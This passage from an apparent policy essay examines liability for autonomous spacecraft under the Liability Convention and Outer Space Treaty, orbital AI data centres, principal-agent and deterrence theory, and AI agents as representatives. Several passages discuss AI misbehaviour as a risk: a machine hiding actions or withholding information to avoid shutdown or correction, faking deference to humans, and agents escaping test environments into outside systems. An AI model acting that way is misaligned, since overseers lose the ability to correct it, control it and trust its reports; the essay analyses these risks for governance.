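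The victim's government has one year from the damage, or from the identification of the launching state, to present a claim through diplomatic channels. If negotiations do not settle the claim within a year, either government can demand a Claims Commission. Each government appoints one member, and the two governments choose a chair together. The Commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

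Governments have seldom tested these liability rules. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million without admitting liability. The circumstances favoured Canada, since the satellite's owner was known and Canada did not have to prove fault. Even so, the settlement took three years and left open whether the cost of searching for debris and cleaning it up counts as "damage" under the Convention.

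A claim under the Liability Convention over the collision of 10 February 2009 would have required proof of fault. Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one, about 790 km above Siberia, producing some 2,000 pieces of trackable debris. Cosmos 2251 had been left in orbit and could not manoeuvre. Iridium 33 could have avoided it, but public tracking data had predicted a miss of several hundred metres. No binding rule told either side what to do, and neither government brought a claim. Russia would have been in an odd position anyway, because Iridium 33 was launched on a Russian rocket from Baikonur, which made Russia a launching state of both satellites.

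### Two satellites with learned avoidance software

Suppose an Australian company's small satellite, worth $2 million, is due to pass close to a Japanese weather satellite worth $200 million. Each operator has trained its software on past encounters, nearly all of them with debris or with satellites that held their course. Eight hours before the pass, both programs receive the same warning. Each raises its satellite by 300 metres without announcing the manoeuvre, and the satellites collide.

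The first step is to identify the launching states. The Japanese satellite flew from Japan on a Japanese rocket, so Japan is its only launching state. The Australian satellite flew from Florida, so the United States is a launching state because its territory was used. Australia is also a launching state if its company's purchase of the launch counts as Australia "procuring" it. Governments often accept that it does, but the Convention does not settle the question.

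States that launch an object jointly are each liable for the whole damage, so Japan could in principle claim everything from the United States, whose citizens had no part in the software. The United States would reply that the fault, if any, belongs to a company for which Australia is responsible. If the Japanese satellite had also been launched from Florida, the United States would be a launching state of both objects, as Russia was in 2009, and Japan would do better to claim from Australia alone.

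Japan then has to prove fault, and it has several places to look.

| Possible fault on the Australian side | Evidence Japan would need |
|---|---|
| Design: the software had no rule for deciding which satellite gives way | Design documents; the code that turns the model's output into a manoeuvre |
| Training: the examples included hardly any satellites that move | A record of the training data |
| Testing: the company never ran the software against another operator's | Test results for the exact version in flight |
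| Deployment: the company used it in a busy orbit without publishing planned moves | Licence conditions; records of what it shared and when |
| Failure to override: staff had hours to cancel the climb and did not | Alerts, staff messages and the log of commands |

Most of the evidence on design, training and testing is in a private company's files in Australia, and the Convention gives Japan no power to demand it. Deployment and override are easier to prove because the Japanese operator has part of the record, such as an unanswered message. Both satellites were destroyed, so neither government can recover data that had not reached the ground.

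Taylor Wessing expects operators to argue that a learned behaviour was unforeseeable and that they had taken all due care. I would give this argument little weight here. An operator can foresee that another satellite might also move without predicting the exact manoeuvre, and a careful operator would have tested for that. The argument is stronger when the software passed demanding tests and then failed in a way no one had seen before. In that case there may be no fault and no compensation, but the same is true if a well-made thruster fails without warning. Learned software may make such accidents more common, and it makes fault harder to prove.

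Japan's case is difficult because its own operator made all the same mistakes. If a commission divided the fault equally, Australia would owe Japan $100 million and Japan would owe Australia $1 million, so Australia would pay a net $99 million. But the Convention has no rule for dividing fault between the two colliding parties, so a commission would have to base one on its general instruction to apply "justice and equity". Insurers would probably pay for whatever the operators had insured, and the governments would negotiate quietly or drop the matter.

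The rules treat a third country somewhat better. If debris from the crash destroyed an Indian satellite, India could claim the whole loss from either Australia or Japan once it proved that one of them was at fault. Australia and Japan would divide the compensation by their shares of fault, or equally if nobody could establish the shares.

### The same dispute on the Moon

Suppose Starpath's robot drives into a Chinese rover near the lunar south pole. The fault rule still applies, because the robot damaged a space object away from Earth. The United States is a launching state, and under Article VI it is responsible for Starpath.

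Fault would be easier to show than in orbit. A rover can stop and wait, and a person on Earth can answer in seconds if a relay is available, so Starpath would have to explain why it let the rover continue near someone else's equipment. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty also requires states to show "due regard" for one another's interests, and to consult before an activity they have reason to believe would cause harmful interference. If China had published its rover's position and nobody in the United States had consulted China, that failure would support the claim.

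The facts might be harder to establish, since radar networks track satellites but not rovers. China would have its own rover's data, perhaps some images from orbit, and whatever Starpath chose to release. Article XII opens equipment on the Moon to visits by other states' representatives, subject to reciprocity and reasonable notice, but no one is currently on the Moon to make such a visit.

Some kinds of damage may fall outside the Convention's fault rule. The rule covers only damage to space objects and to people or property "on board" them. An astronaut walking on the surface is not on board a space object, and a landing pad made of melted lunar soil is arguably not a space object, since nobody launched it. Injured parties might instead rely on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, which is broader and does not explicitly require fault, but no one knows how a commission or court would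 treat such a claim. Whether a company that loses access to ice has lost property depends on who owns the ice.

### Contact points and orbital data

The simplest way to avoid the collision between the Australian and Japanese satellites would have been for each operator to know the other's plans. COPUOS's *Draft recommendations of the Expert Group on Space Situational Awareness* (2026) makes two recommendations on this. Space situational awareness means knowing where objects are and where they are going. The recommendations, in the version of 12 June, are voluntary and not yet final.

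The first concerns contact information. Operators should share an e-mail address, a telephone number and a list of their satellites. They may name a main contact, an on-duty contact available at any hour, and a contact at the tracking service that acts for them. A state that prefers to coordinate through a single national body may name that body instead. The draft recommends generic addresses rather than those of named individuals, presumably because people change jobs.

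The second covers the data needed to predict a collision: the satellite's expected path and the uncertainty in it, planned manoeuvres, collision warnings, the satellite's size and its ability to move. Operators would share these at their own discretion. UNOOSA lists consistent data formats as part of the group's mandate. Autonomous systems need them because software can only act on plans in a format it can read.

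These measures would have helped ESA in 2019, when it could not reach SpaceX about Aeolus. They could also have helped the two climbing satellites, since staff had hours to telephone each other and agree which one should move. If a warning came only minutes before a pass, a call would be too slow, and the software would have to publish its plan and check for the other satellite's plan before firing the thrusters. The draft also contains no rule on which satellite gives way. Its item on a satellite's ability to move could also cover whether the satellite moves without human approval.

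Martinez reports that, after failing to agree in June, the group planned up to four more meetings before February 2027. In *SSA Coordination in Focus at 69th Session of UN COPUOS*, the US Office of Space Commerce expects the group to finish and present its recommendations during 2027. Even voluntary recommendations could affect claims, because an operator that ignored them would find it harder to convince a commission that it had been careful.

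### Proposals for repairing liability

Some lawyers see no need for new rules because states are already responsible for their companies' machines, and Article VI has no exception for machines that decide alone. I think this view is right for damage on Earth, because the victim of a falling satellite gets compensation whether a person, a neural network or a broken valve brought it down. But for damage in space, the victim must still prove fault, usually from records that the other side controls, and may be unable to do so even though a state is responsible for the machine.

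A defined standard of care would help with that. It might require an operator to publish its manoeuvres, test its software against satellites that also manoeuvre, and keep someone on duty who can override it. National regulators could write this standard into licences now, and a claims commission could use it to judge fault without any change to the treaty. The standard could fall behind the technology, and operators could treat it as a checklist, so a company that met every item could escape liability for a danger it knew about. A standard based on results, such as showing that the software copes with another manoeuvring satellite, is less open to this problem than one that prescribes a technique.

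Strict liability would extend the rule for damage on Earth to space, so that whoever operates an autonomous system pays for the damage it causes, with or without fault. Victims would not need the operator's files to prove fault, and the cost would fall on those who chose the technology. The rule works badly when two active satellites collide, since each has damaged the other. In the example, Australia would owe Japan the full $200 million and receive $2 million back, although both operators made the same mistake. A poor country with one cheap satellite might then hesitate to fly near expensive ones. Operators would also have a reason to describe their software as "automated" rather than autonomous. The case for strict liability is much stronger when the victim could not have avoided the accident, as with an astronaut on foot or an instrument fixed to the ground. Adopting the rule would require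 a treaty amendment, which would bind only the states that accept it.

Compulsory insurance would make compensation available even if the operator had gone bankrupt, and insurers might require tests that a regulator had not thought of. Taylor Wessing warns that insurers might instead charge prohibitive premiums or refuse cover, because they cannot price a risk that depends on an undefined standard of fault. They also have very few accidents to learn from.

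A pooled fund could pay when nobody can prove fault or trace a piece of debris to its owner. Companies that receive oil by sea already pay into similar international funds for oil spills. An annual levy of $5,000 on each of 15,000 satellites, for example, would raise $75 million a year, less than half the price of the Japanese weather satellite. A flat levy would also make careful operators subsidise careless ones, and a chain of collisions could empty the fund.

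To preserve evidence, a regulator could require operators to keep decision logs that record the data the software received, the exact version that ran, the options it considered and the command it sent. Such a log may not explain a neural network's choice, but investigators could run the same version on the same data and see what it does when they change one input. Operators will object that logs reveal trade secrets or military information and use scarce radio capacity. An independent body could hold the logs under seal, and a satellite could transmit a full record only for close encounters, before it manoeuvres. The rule would need a penalty for missing data. For instance, a commission could be allowed to assume the worst about an operator that cannot produce its log. I would start with logs because they are useful under every liability rule.

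If the AI had legal personality, it could owe compensation itself, as a company can. *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*, by Tricco, Almenar and colleagues, raises this possibility and asks whether the software developer's state might be at fault, but leaves both questions open. A legal person with its own insured fund might be useful on a mission that outlives the company that launched it, but it adds little in other cases. The AI would have only the money it was given, and its owner could give it too little and leave the victim with the loss. Claims under the Convention are also made between states, so someone would still have to decide which state is liable for the AI. The Convention gives no claim against the developer's state unless it is also a launching state, though an operator that has paid compensation could sue the developer under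 ordinary contract or product law.

### Whose law governs an AI model in orbit

Data centres in orbit raise a different legal problem, because the most likely harm comes from what an AI model tells someone on Earth. The projects are still small. Google launched its first AI server satellite in October 2026, and it can run for only 15 minutes at a time (Engadget, *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*, 2026). Blue Origin is due to launch larger ones from early 2029. On 1 December, Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). Starmind has a licence, but the deadline for its first working satellite is seven years away.

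Cooling is one reason for the slow start, since a spacecraft can shed heat only by radiating it. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, cites about 13,000 square feet of panel for each megawatt of computing. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre, the size of a large campus on Earth, would need about 1.2 square kilometres of panel. Rick Ward, whose start-up OrbitsEdge builds small computers for other companies' satellites, told Saxena that the first uses will be modest, such as analysing images on board.

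Under Article VIII, the state of registry has jurisdiction over the satellite, and therefore over the computer on it. It can apply its criminal law, order the operator to switch the computer off, or extend particular statutes to orbit. US patent law, for example, treats an invention used on a space object under American jurisdiction as used in the United States, with some exceptions. A state can also regulate its own companies wherever they act, whether or not it registered the satellite, and many laws depend on where the effects occur. The EU's AI Act covers some providers and users outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so a company could not escape it by moving the servers into orbit.

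These claims can overlap even in a small project. In November 2026 Sophia Space (2026), a company in California, announced that its operating system was running on several satellites belonging to Kepler Communications, a Canadian company. If those satellites are on Canada's registry, Canada can regulate them as space objects, while the United States can regulate Sophia. Suppose a customer in Brazil uses the system to run a French company's model, which analyses a storm incorrectly. Brazilian courts might hear the customer's case under Brazilian law or the law named in the contract. If Canada and the United States gave conflicting orders about the software, Canada's would probably prevail in practice, because Kepler controls the satellites' power supply.

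The Liability Convention is unlikely to cover the misread storm. It defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, and lawyers have long argued over whether this covers harm from a faulty signal, such as a wrong navigation fix, rather than a physical impact. If it did, the launching state would be absolutely liable for injuries on Earth caused by a wrong answer, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended. For most such errors, national law on contracts, negligence and defective products is the better guide.

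An operator could register its satellites in a country with weak rules only if that country is a launching state, and the operator's home state would remain responsible under Article VI. Software that spread one task across satellites on different registries would be harder to regulate, because the governing law might change while the model was working. Licences could require operators to record which satellite performed each part of a task, and to name in advance one state whose regulator can order the whole system to stop.

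## Making the system act for human interests

A regulator can order a machine to stop, but someone must still decide whose wishes it follows while it runs. It could serve the operator, the state that licensed it, humanity in general, the people who later settle nearby, or people not yet born. Their interests can conflict even over a single patch of ice.

Suppose Starpath's rover finds a thick layer of ice in a shaded crater near the Moon's south pole, 200 metres from a Chinese instrument.

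| Possible principal | What it might want | How its wish reaches the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Starpath | Dig the thickest ice now | Direct commands |
| US government | Stay 500 metres from the Chinese instrument | Licence conditions |
| Humanity | Take an undisturbed core before anyone digs | Only if a state or company adopts the rule |
| Later settlers | Keep the ice near the base as drinking water | No channel until they arrive |
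| Future people | Leave some of the ice | No channel |

The rover cannot dig the thickest ice and also stay 500 metres from the instrument. Starpath's licence settles that conflict, because the company must obey it. Resolving the other conflicts depends on somebody in power choosing to care. SpaceWatch.Global's *One Moon, Many Interests* (2025) calls the shaded polar regions irreplaceable for science, but a scientist in Kenya who agrees cannot command the rover. The US government does not reliably represent humanity, because it may want Starpath to dig early to keep a rival out. Settlers who live beside the rover and drink water from the ice it digs would have a stronger claim to overrule it than staff in California do, and they would be physically able to unplug it.

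The designer therefore needs to set an order of priority before launch and decide who may change it. Otherwise, the rover will act for whoever controls the radio link.

### Why a machine is not an envoy of mankind

Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, requires states to regard astronauts as "envoys of mankind". States must help astronauts in distress, return them promptly, and warn other states of dangers to astronauts' lives or health. Space lawyers have begun to ask whether a robot that explores in people's place could also hold that title, which seems to offer a simple way to make it act for human interests.

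The title carries less legal weight than it seems to, even for people. Like most writers, Gal (1993), in *Air Crew and Space Crew*, reads it as a moral description of human beings in space. Mankind is not a political unit or a subject of international law, so it cannot appoint an envoy. Astronauts also keep their nationality, and Gal calls it absurd to conclude that they hold an envoy's legal rights. Another lawyer had wanted to reserve the title for astronauts on missions for the good of all mankind, but Gal thought such subjective conditions dangerous. A state could then question a mission's purpose before rescuing its crew. According to Sreejith, later space law largely dropped the phrase and used "personnel" instead.

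The duties in Article V of the treaty protect human life, so they do not cover a rover. Article VIII treats a rover as an object with an owner and a state of registry, and other states must return it if they find it. States could agree to call a robot an envoy, but that would not settle whether the rover in the crater should dig.

### What a principal cannot see or write down

Economists explained in the 1970s why an agent may serve its principal badly even under a carefully written contract. Stephen Ross set out the standard form of the problem in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973). The principal chooses a rule for paying the agent, the agent then chooses an action, and the principal wants the rule that leads to the best action. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this framework to software that acts for people, and notes that people delegate work when they lack the skill for it or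 delegating is more efficient.

To see the difficulties more easily, suppose Starpath pays a human contractor to run the rover. The contractor knows how worn the digging drum is and Starpath doesn't, so the contractor can overcharge for the job. This problem is called hidden information. There is also a problem of hidden action, because Starpath can't see how carefully the contractor drives, and a poor load of ice could mean carelessness or dry soil.

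A bonus can help with hidden action. Suppose careful driving costs the firm $1 million and raises the chance of a full load from 50 to 80 percent. Careful driving then raises the expected payment from a bonus of B dollars for a full load by 0.3 × B, so B must be at least about $3.3 million to cover the firm's cost. The firm now loses money when it drives carefully but the soil is dry, and if it dislikes risk it will want higher pay to compensate. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that the principal does better by also basing pay on any other measurement that carries information about the agent's effort, which here could include records of wheel slip.

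Measurement also costs money. *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, defines the cost of using an agent as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent still doesn't act quite as the principal would have. A sensible principal stops adding monitoring when another dollar spent on it would save less than a dollar, so some loss is normal.

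The contract will also have gaps. It may not cover a foreign rover that breaks down across the only track. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons for such gaps: the parties fail to imagine a case, think it too expensive to write down, or know that no court could verify what happened. Whoever has the right to decide then fills the gap. Economists including Oliver Hart concluded that this right should go to the party whose choices outside the contract most affect the joint result.

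### Which remedies carry over to machines

A contractor already wants money before Starpath offers any, whereas a machine has only the objective its designers gave it or one it picked up in training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that designer and machine share a goal in principle. In practice, the designers can write down only an approximation of what they want, and the machine pursues the approximation, so it may still need an incentive to behave well. Their paper treats this problem as routine, like incomplete contracts. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same view of language models, because nobody can list every possible output and score it.

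Designers set rewards for AI systems in training much as employers offer bonuses, and the economics of bonuses is still useful. When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Schools that pay teachers by test scores, for example, get more test preparation. If Starpath rewards its system for tonnes of ice, it should expect more wear on the drum and more dust reaching its neighbours. It may do better with a weaker reward for tonnage, even though tonnage is the easiest thing to count.

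Economists propose a bolder remedy: sell the agent the whole business, so that it bears every consequence of its choices. For a machine, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this as training on wider results, such as a company's revenue and reputation, as well as the narrow task. That could make the rover a better agent of Starpath, but it would do little for the scientist in Kenya, whose loss does not appear in Starpath's accounts.

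Monitoring carries over well to machines, and in one respect it works better on them, because investigators can rerun the same software on the same data. Its weak point is that people may have the right to intervene without the knowledge needed to use it. An operator on Earth may have full authority over a Mars rover and still approve whatever the rover proposes, because the rover supplied all the evidence. A more capable machine that favoured its present objective might also withhold information that would lead people to change that objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss this as a possibility for future systems, and say that nobody knows whether or how such systems will develop.

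Selection means choosing a good agent before giving it work. Employers can use education as a signal of ability if less able people find it harder to get. An operator can test a version of the software thousands of times and then fly exact copies of it, which no employer can do with a person. The tests show how that version behaves in similar conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest another signal, a machine's willingness to ask for human input. A badly aligned machine loses more by being overruled than a well-aligned one does, so it has more reason not to ask. They add that a machine could fake this signal by asking only when it already agrees with people. Distance weakens the signal further. When an answer takes 40 minutes, even a well-aligned rover has good reason not to ask, so the operator can infer little from its silence.

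Limiting an AI system's authority is the method that carries over best to space. A limit that a separate program enforces holds regardless of the goals a rover has learned, although it cannot cover cases that nobody listed.

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, people rely on norms it never mentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of someone paid to carry boxes across a room who finds a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, because breaking it would bring blame, a bill or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. They conclude that a machine needs a way to consult the norms around it, and that copying one community's values into it would not be enough, since a vase may be worthless in one place and sacred in another. Consulting norms is harder on the Moon than on Earth, where a machine could draw on established law and custom. People have hardly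 begun to agree on norms for lunar activity, such as how much dust one mining operation may throw onto another.

### When punishment is too far away

Incentives include penalties, and distance affects penalties more than any other remedy. The economic theory of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, compares what a violator gains with the penalty it can expect. If the penalty comes late, a violator that cares less about later events will also discount it. A violation is deterred if

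p × d^T × L ≥ g

where p is the probability of detection, d is the factor by which the agent discounts each year of delay, T is the number of years until punishment, L is the size of the penalty and g is the gain.

This example uses the illustrative values p = 0.5, d = 0.97, L = 10 and g = 1. The agent could lose ten times what it could gain, and it treats a penalty one year away as 3 percent smaller than the same penalty today. The example also assumes that news of the violation travels home at the speed of light, and that enforcers then set out at a tenth of that speed.

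| Place of violation | Years until punishment | Left side of the condition | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | close to 0 | about 5 | Yes |
| Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light years | about 47 | about 1.2 | Barely |
| A star 50 light years away | 550 | about 0.0000003 | No |

For Mars, T is near zero because an authority could impose some penalties by radio, such as switching off a function. If it had to send a ship and the trip took two years in all, the left side would still be 4.7. With these numbers, deterrence fails once punishment takes more than about 53 years, which corresponds to a distance of 4.8 light years. Alpha Centauri, which includes Proxima, is the only other star system within that distance. A harsher penalty would not solve the problem at 50 light years, because it would have to be about 38 million times the gain.

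The result for Proxima is fragile. If the chance of detection there were 0.4, the left side would fall to 0.96 and the threat would fail. The calculation holds the chance of detection constant, although detection probably gets harder with distance. It also assumes that the agent takes its gain at once, weighs risks by their average outcome, and believes that someone will still want to punish it decades or centuries later. A violator 50 light years away would have good reason to doubt the last of these, since few governments have lasted 550 years.

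Making the penalty arrive sooner helps more than making it larger. If the agent cared about something on Earth that an authority could take away as soon as the news arrived, the wait at 50 light years would be 50 years instead of 550, and the left side would be about 1.1. An enforcement system on the probe would cut the wait to almost nothing, but someone would have to control that system.

Above all, the condition assumes that the agent responds to penalties. A company does, so Starpath's regulator can deter the company with fines however far away the rover is, as long as evidence reaches Earth. Today's rovers don't weigh penalties. A fine would not deter a more capable machine whose only goal was to collect ice, but the machine might avoid being shut down, since that would stop it collecting ice. It could do so by obeying or by hiding what it does. The discount factor is just as uncertain.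 For a machine that did not discount the future, the left side of the condition would be 5 at any distance, so in principle the threat could deter it anywhere, but nobody can determine a trained system's discount factor by inspecting it. The condition is therefore a much weaker guide to controlling the machine than to controlling people and companies.

### Representing people or carrying out instructions

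A machine that people on Earth cannot correct will have to make choices on someone's behalf, and political theorists have long asked when doing so counts as representation. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) remains the usual starting point. One account defines a representative as someone whom others have authorised to act for them, and another as someone who must answer to them afterwards. Pitkin found both incomplete because they leave out what a representative should do between being authorised and being held to account. She argued that representatives act in the interest of the people they represent while staying responsive to them. The people represented must be able to judge and object, which distinguishes representation from looking after someone helpless.

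Starpath's rover falls short of this. Only Starpath has authorised it, and it carries out instructions. People can switch it off or replace it, but it is not accountable for anything, and outsiders have no way to object. An AI with a public mandate, a way for people to correct it, and a human office that answered for its decisions could come closer, although the accountability would then come from the office.

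*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower test, under which an AI represents a person if putting it in the person's place leads the group to an equivalent outcome. Researchers can measure this, which is an advantage over Pitkin's standard. But an AI that accurately predicts someone's vote could pass the test even if the person never agreed to let anyone vote for them.

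Theorists also disagree about how much independence a representative should have. A delegate does what constituents ask, while a trustee does what seems best for them. Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, told his voters in 1774 that a representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Distant machines would need to act more like trustees because of light delay. A machine on the Moon can get instructions from Earth within seconds, but a probe at Proxima Centauri would wait years for each answer.

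*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of how AI models act as trustees. The researchers wrote profiles of 100 imaginary American voters and had four language models vote on public policies on their behalf. In the delegate role, a model predicted how the voter would vote. In the trustee role, it estimated how well off each outcome would leave the voter over time and chose the better one. The researchers also recorded how each model voted when it had no voter to represent.

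On contested policies, the trustee role moved votes towards the model's own default. With heavy weight on long-term interests, agreement with the default rose from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. On questions where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards the experts. This may not reflect better judgement, because every model's default already matched the experts on those questions, so a simple drift towards the default would explain both results. The voters were invented and the models are now old, so the exact numbers matter little. The results are a worry for space because the machines furthest from correction would have to act as trustees, the role in which a model's own leanings had the most effect.

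### Combining preferences

A machine that serves many people also needs a rule for turning their wishes into one decision. Majority voting can fail at this even with three voters. Suppose a miner, a scientist and a guardian for future people rank three uses of the ice:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | Dig | Study | Leave |
| Scientist | Study | Leave | Dig |
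| Guardian | Leave | Dig | Study |

Two of the three prefer digging over studying the ice, two prefer studying it over leaving it alone, and two prefer leaving it alone over digging, so the group's preferences form a cycle. If software compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third option always wins, so the programmer who sets the order decides what happens to the ice.

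Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever rule removes every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings happen to be. It rules out meeting all of these conditions together:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
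- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Group decisions are still possible under the theorem. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the options lie on a single scale, such as how much ice to dig, and each person has a favourite amount and likes options less the further they are from it. A rule can also use the strength of people's preferences, but then someone must decide how to compare a miner's loss of profit with a scientist's loss of data. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that any coherent standard of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that some people will disagree with it. If an engineer chooses the rule in private, the engineer makes that judgement for everyone.

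*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write and rank statements for absent users. It combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements and resolves circles by the strength of the majorities. The method does not meet Arrow's condition about pairs, since adding a third statement can change the order of the other two. The team compared it with nine other ways of producing a statement, using AI models as judges on ten topics. Agents most often recognised the Schulze winner as their own position, but it was vague. A single AI model told to be specific wrote the most usable statement, but agents were less likely to see it as theirs. This would be a serious problem for a machine in space, because everyone might endorse "use the ice responsibly", but a rover needs instructions that specify where to dig and when to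 stop.

### Whether AI agents represent people faithfully

The best argument for AI representatives is that most people have no representation in the decisions that affect them. Few have time to read a draft on lunar safety, and fewer can spend a week in Vienna discussing it. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that would vote on each law according to its owner's preferences. Human politicians are an imperfect standard for comparison, since political representation already has a principal-agent problem, as *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews mathematical models of repeated votes on public budgets, in which minorities got what they wanted more often when artificial delegates stood in for absent voters. Settlers on Mars would gain the most, because light delay would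 keep them out of any live meeting on Earth.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested the idea on 746 people. An AI agent interviewed each person and then discussed with agents for other, simulated people how to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. The participants also tried giving their views to a single AI and joining the discussion themselves, where all the other members were AI agents. They preferred having an agent to the single AI, and the agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part themselves. Most still preferred to take part themselves.

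In nearly 6,000 further discussions with simulated people only, agents did move the result towards the views of the people they represented. They moved it further when instructed to write long messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke late. Claude Opus 5 gained more influence than four rival models, and Mistral Large gained less. If states negotiated through such agents, a country's influence would depend partly on which model it could afford and how well its officials wrote prompts.

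Low and colleagues found signs that agents understate the differences between the people they represent. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more (average similarity 0.745) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. The similarity scores are indirect evidence, since the users may actually have agreed, and only 33 opinions came from interviews. They are consistent, however, with what Fulay and colleagues found about defaults.

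Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 ever did, and future people cannot correct an agent at all. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on correction to keep up with changing values. People's views on mining the Moon may be quite different in 30 years, and an agent that nobody updates would keep voting based on the old ones.

Some objections would remain even if agents represented people faithfully. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* argues that people cannot develop civic virtue by handing politics to a machine, and that open contest between human opponents brings out information that agents talking among themselves would miss. Anthis and colleagues found some support for this, as people changed their views more when they joined the discussion than when an agent spoke for them. They recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, and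 the evidence does not support going much further.

A faithful agent also stays within the authority it was given. Anthis and colleagues note that in numerous incidents groups of AI agents have left their test environments and gained access to outside companies' systems. These incidents don't show how often agents fail, and they involved general-purpose agents with far more freedom than a mining rover. They are still a strong reason to enforce limits outside the agent, because an agent may misread or ignore an instruction to stay within scope.

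### Registered authority for machines that negotiate

Two machines in space may need to reach an agreement faster than their operators can. Two satellites might agree on which one moves to avoid a collision, or Starpath's rover might agree with a Chinese rover on which uses a narrow track first. Each side then needs to know whether the agreement binds the other machine's operator.

Jesús Bernal Allende, who runs a consultancy called IURUS, proposes a public register of what each AI system is authorized to do. In an interview by Durrett, in *Beyond ‘Do No Harm’*, he says that each system should have a "registered authority profile" that others can consult before dealing with it. Agreements within the registered scope would bind the operator, but others would not. Operators would have reason to be accurate, because claiming too little authority would lose them useful deals and too much would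 expose them to liability. Bernal Allende is promoting his own book and register, and no state has written such profiles into law.

A profile for Starpath's rover might let it agree on routes and timing for up to 24 hours, but not promise payment or permanently give up a site. Such profiles are sensible for routine traffic. They would have helped the two satellites that both climbed, if both profiles had included the same rule on who gives way. Like operators' contact details, profiles could go into the UN register without a new treaty.

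The profile would show which commitments a machine may make, but an inspector would still have to check that the software carries them out and that the entry matches the version now flying. Too much detail would also help rivals, who would wait eleven minutes if the register showed that the rover always yields after ten. Military operators would publish little or nothing.

Bernal Allende would also make operators liable when a system acts outside its certified scope, even if the action does good. That would discourage operators from letting a satellite make an unlisted manoeuvre to save a crew, so each profile should include a general permission to prevent death or serious damage.

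A larger problem is that an agreement between machines can harm people who are not party to it. Two rovers, each acting within its registered scope, could divide a crater between them and leave nothing for anyone else. No state can claim the crater, and a machine cannot have more authority than its principal, so a profile should exclude any agreement that closes an area to third parties. Someone would still have to object on behalf of those third parties, and many of the countries concerned have nothing on the Moon.

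### States without a space programme

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Jardine's *Lunar Takes #2* reports that, as of October 2026, 76 countries have signed the Artemis Accords and 13 belong to the lunar research station that China and Russia are planning, but only five countries have made a soft landing on the Moon.

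The treaty gives other countries an interest in lunar activity but few means of protecting it. The duty to consult under Article IX protects only activities in space, so it doesn't help a country that has none. Article XII allows visits to stations on the basis of reciprocity, which is of little use to a country with no station and no way of reaching the Moon. Article XI is more helpful because states agree to inform the UN and the public, as far as is feasible, of the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities. If operators published enough, a country without a rocket could learn from these reports where the ice is and who is digging it.

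COPUOS at least gives each member a veto, because it decides by consensus. Open Lunar Foundation's *June Updates* describes it as the only multilateral forum that regularly brings all the major spacefaring nations together, though the foundation has a stake in the Committee as one of its permanent observers. Some countries that have never landed on the Moon have real influence in the Committee. For example, a Pakistani diplomat, Hasan Abbas, co-chairs its team on lunar consultations. However, members can veto the Committee's texts but not operations on the Moon, so when they cannot agree, the countries and companies with machines there set the practice.

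Expert groups let more kinds of people in. A paper circulated by the United Nations (2023) describes a group on lunar activities that began work in 2021, with 37 expert members who decided by consensus. The members came from space agencies, companies, universities and civil society, and took part as individuals. By Pitkin's standard, they did not represent their countries, because no country authorised its nationals to speak for it or could hold them to account.

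The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) proposes a regular conference of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty, like those that other treaties have. The conference could issue guidance on the existing text without amending it, so states would not need to ratify each decision. It would include treaty parties that are not members of COPUOS. The major powers would have to agree to attend, and if the conference also required consensus, it could stall as COPUOS does.

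Giving states seats would still leave out some of the people affected. In 2024 the Navajo Nation objected when an American company tried to send human remains to the Moon, which many Navajo hold sacred. In international law the United States represents the Navajo, but it was also responsible for the company. A licensing process could let such groups be heard before launch, when a regulator can still change the mission.

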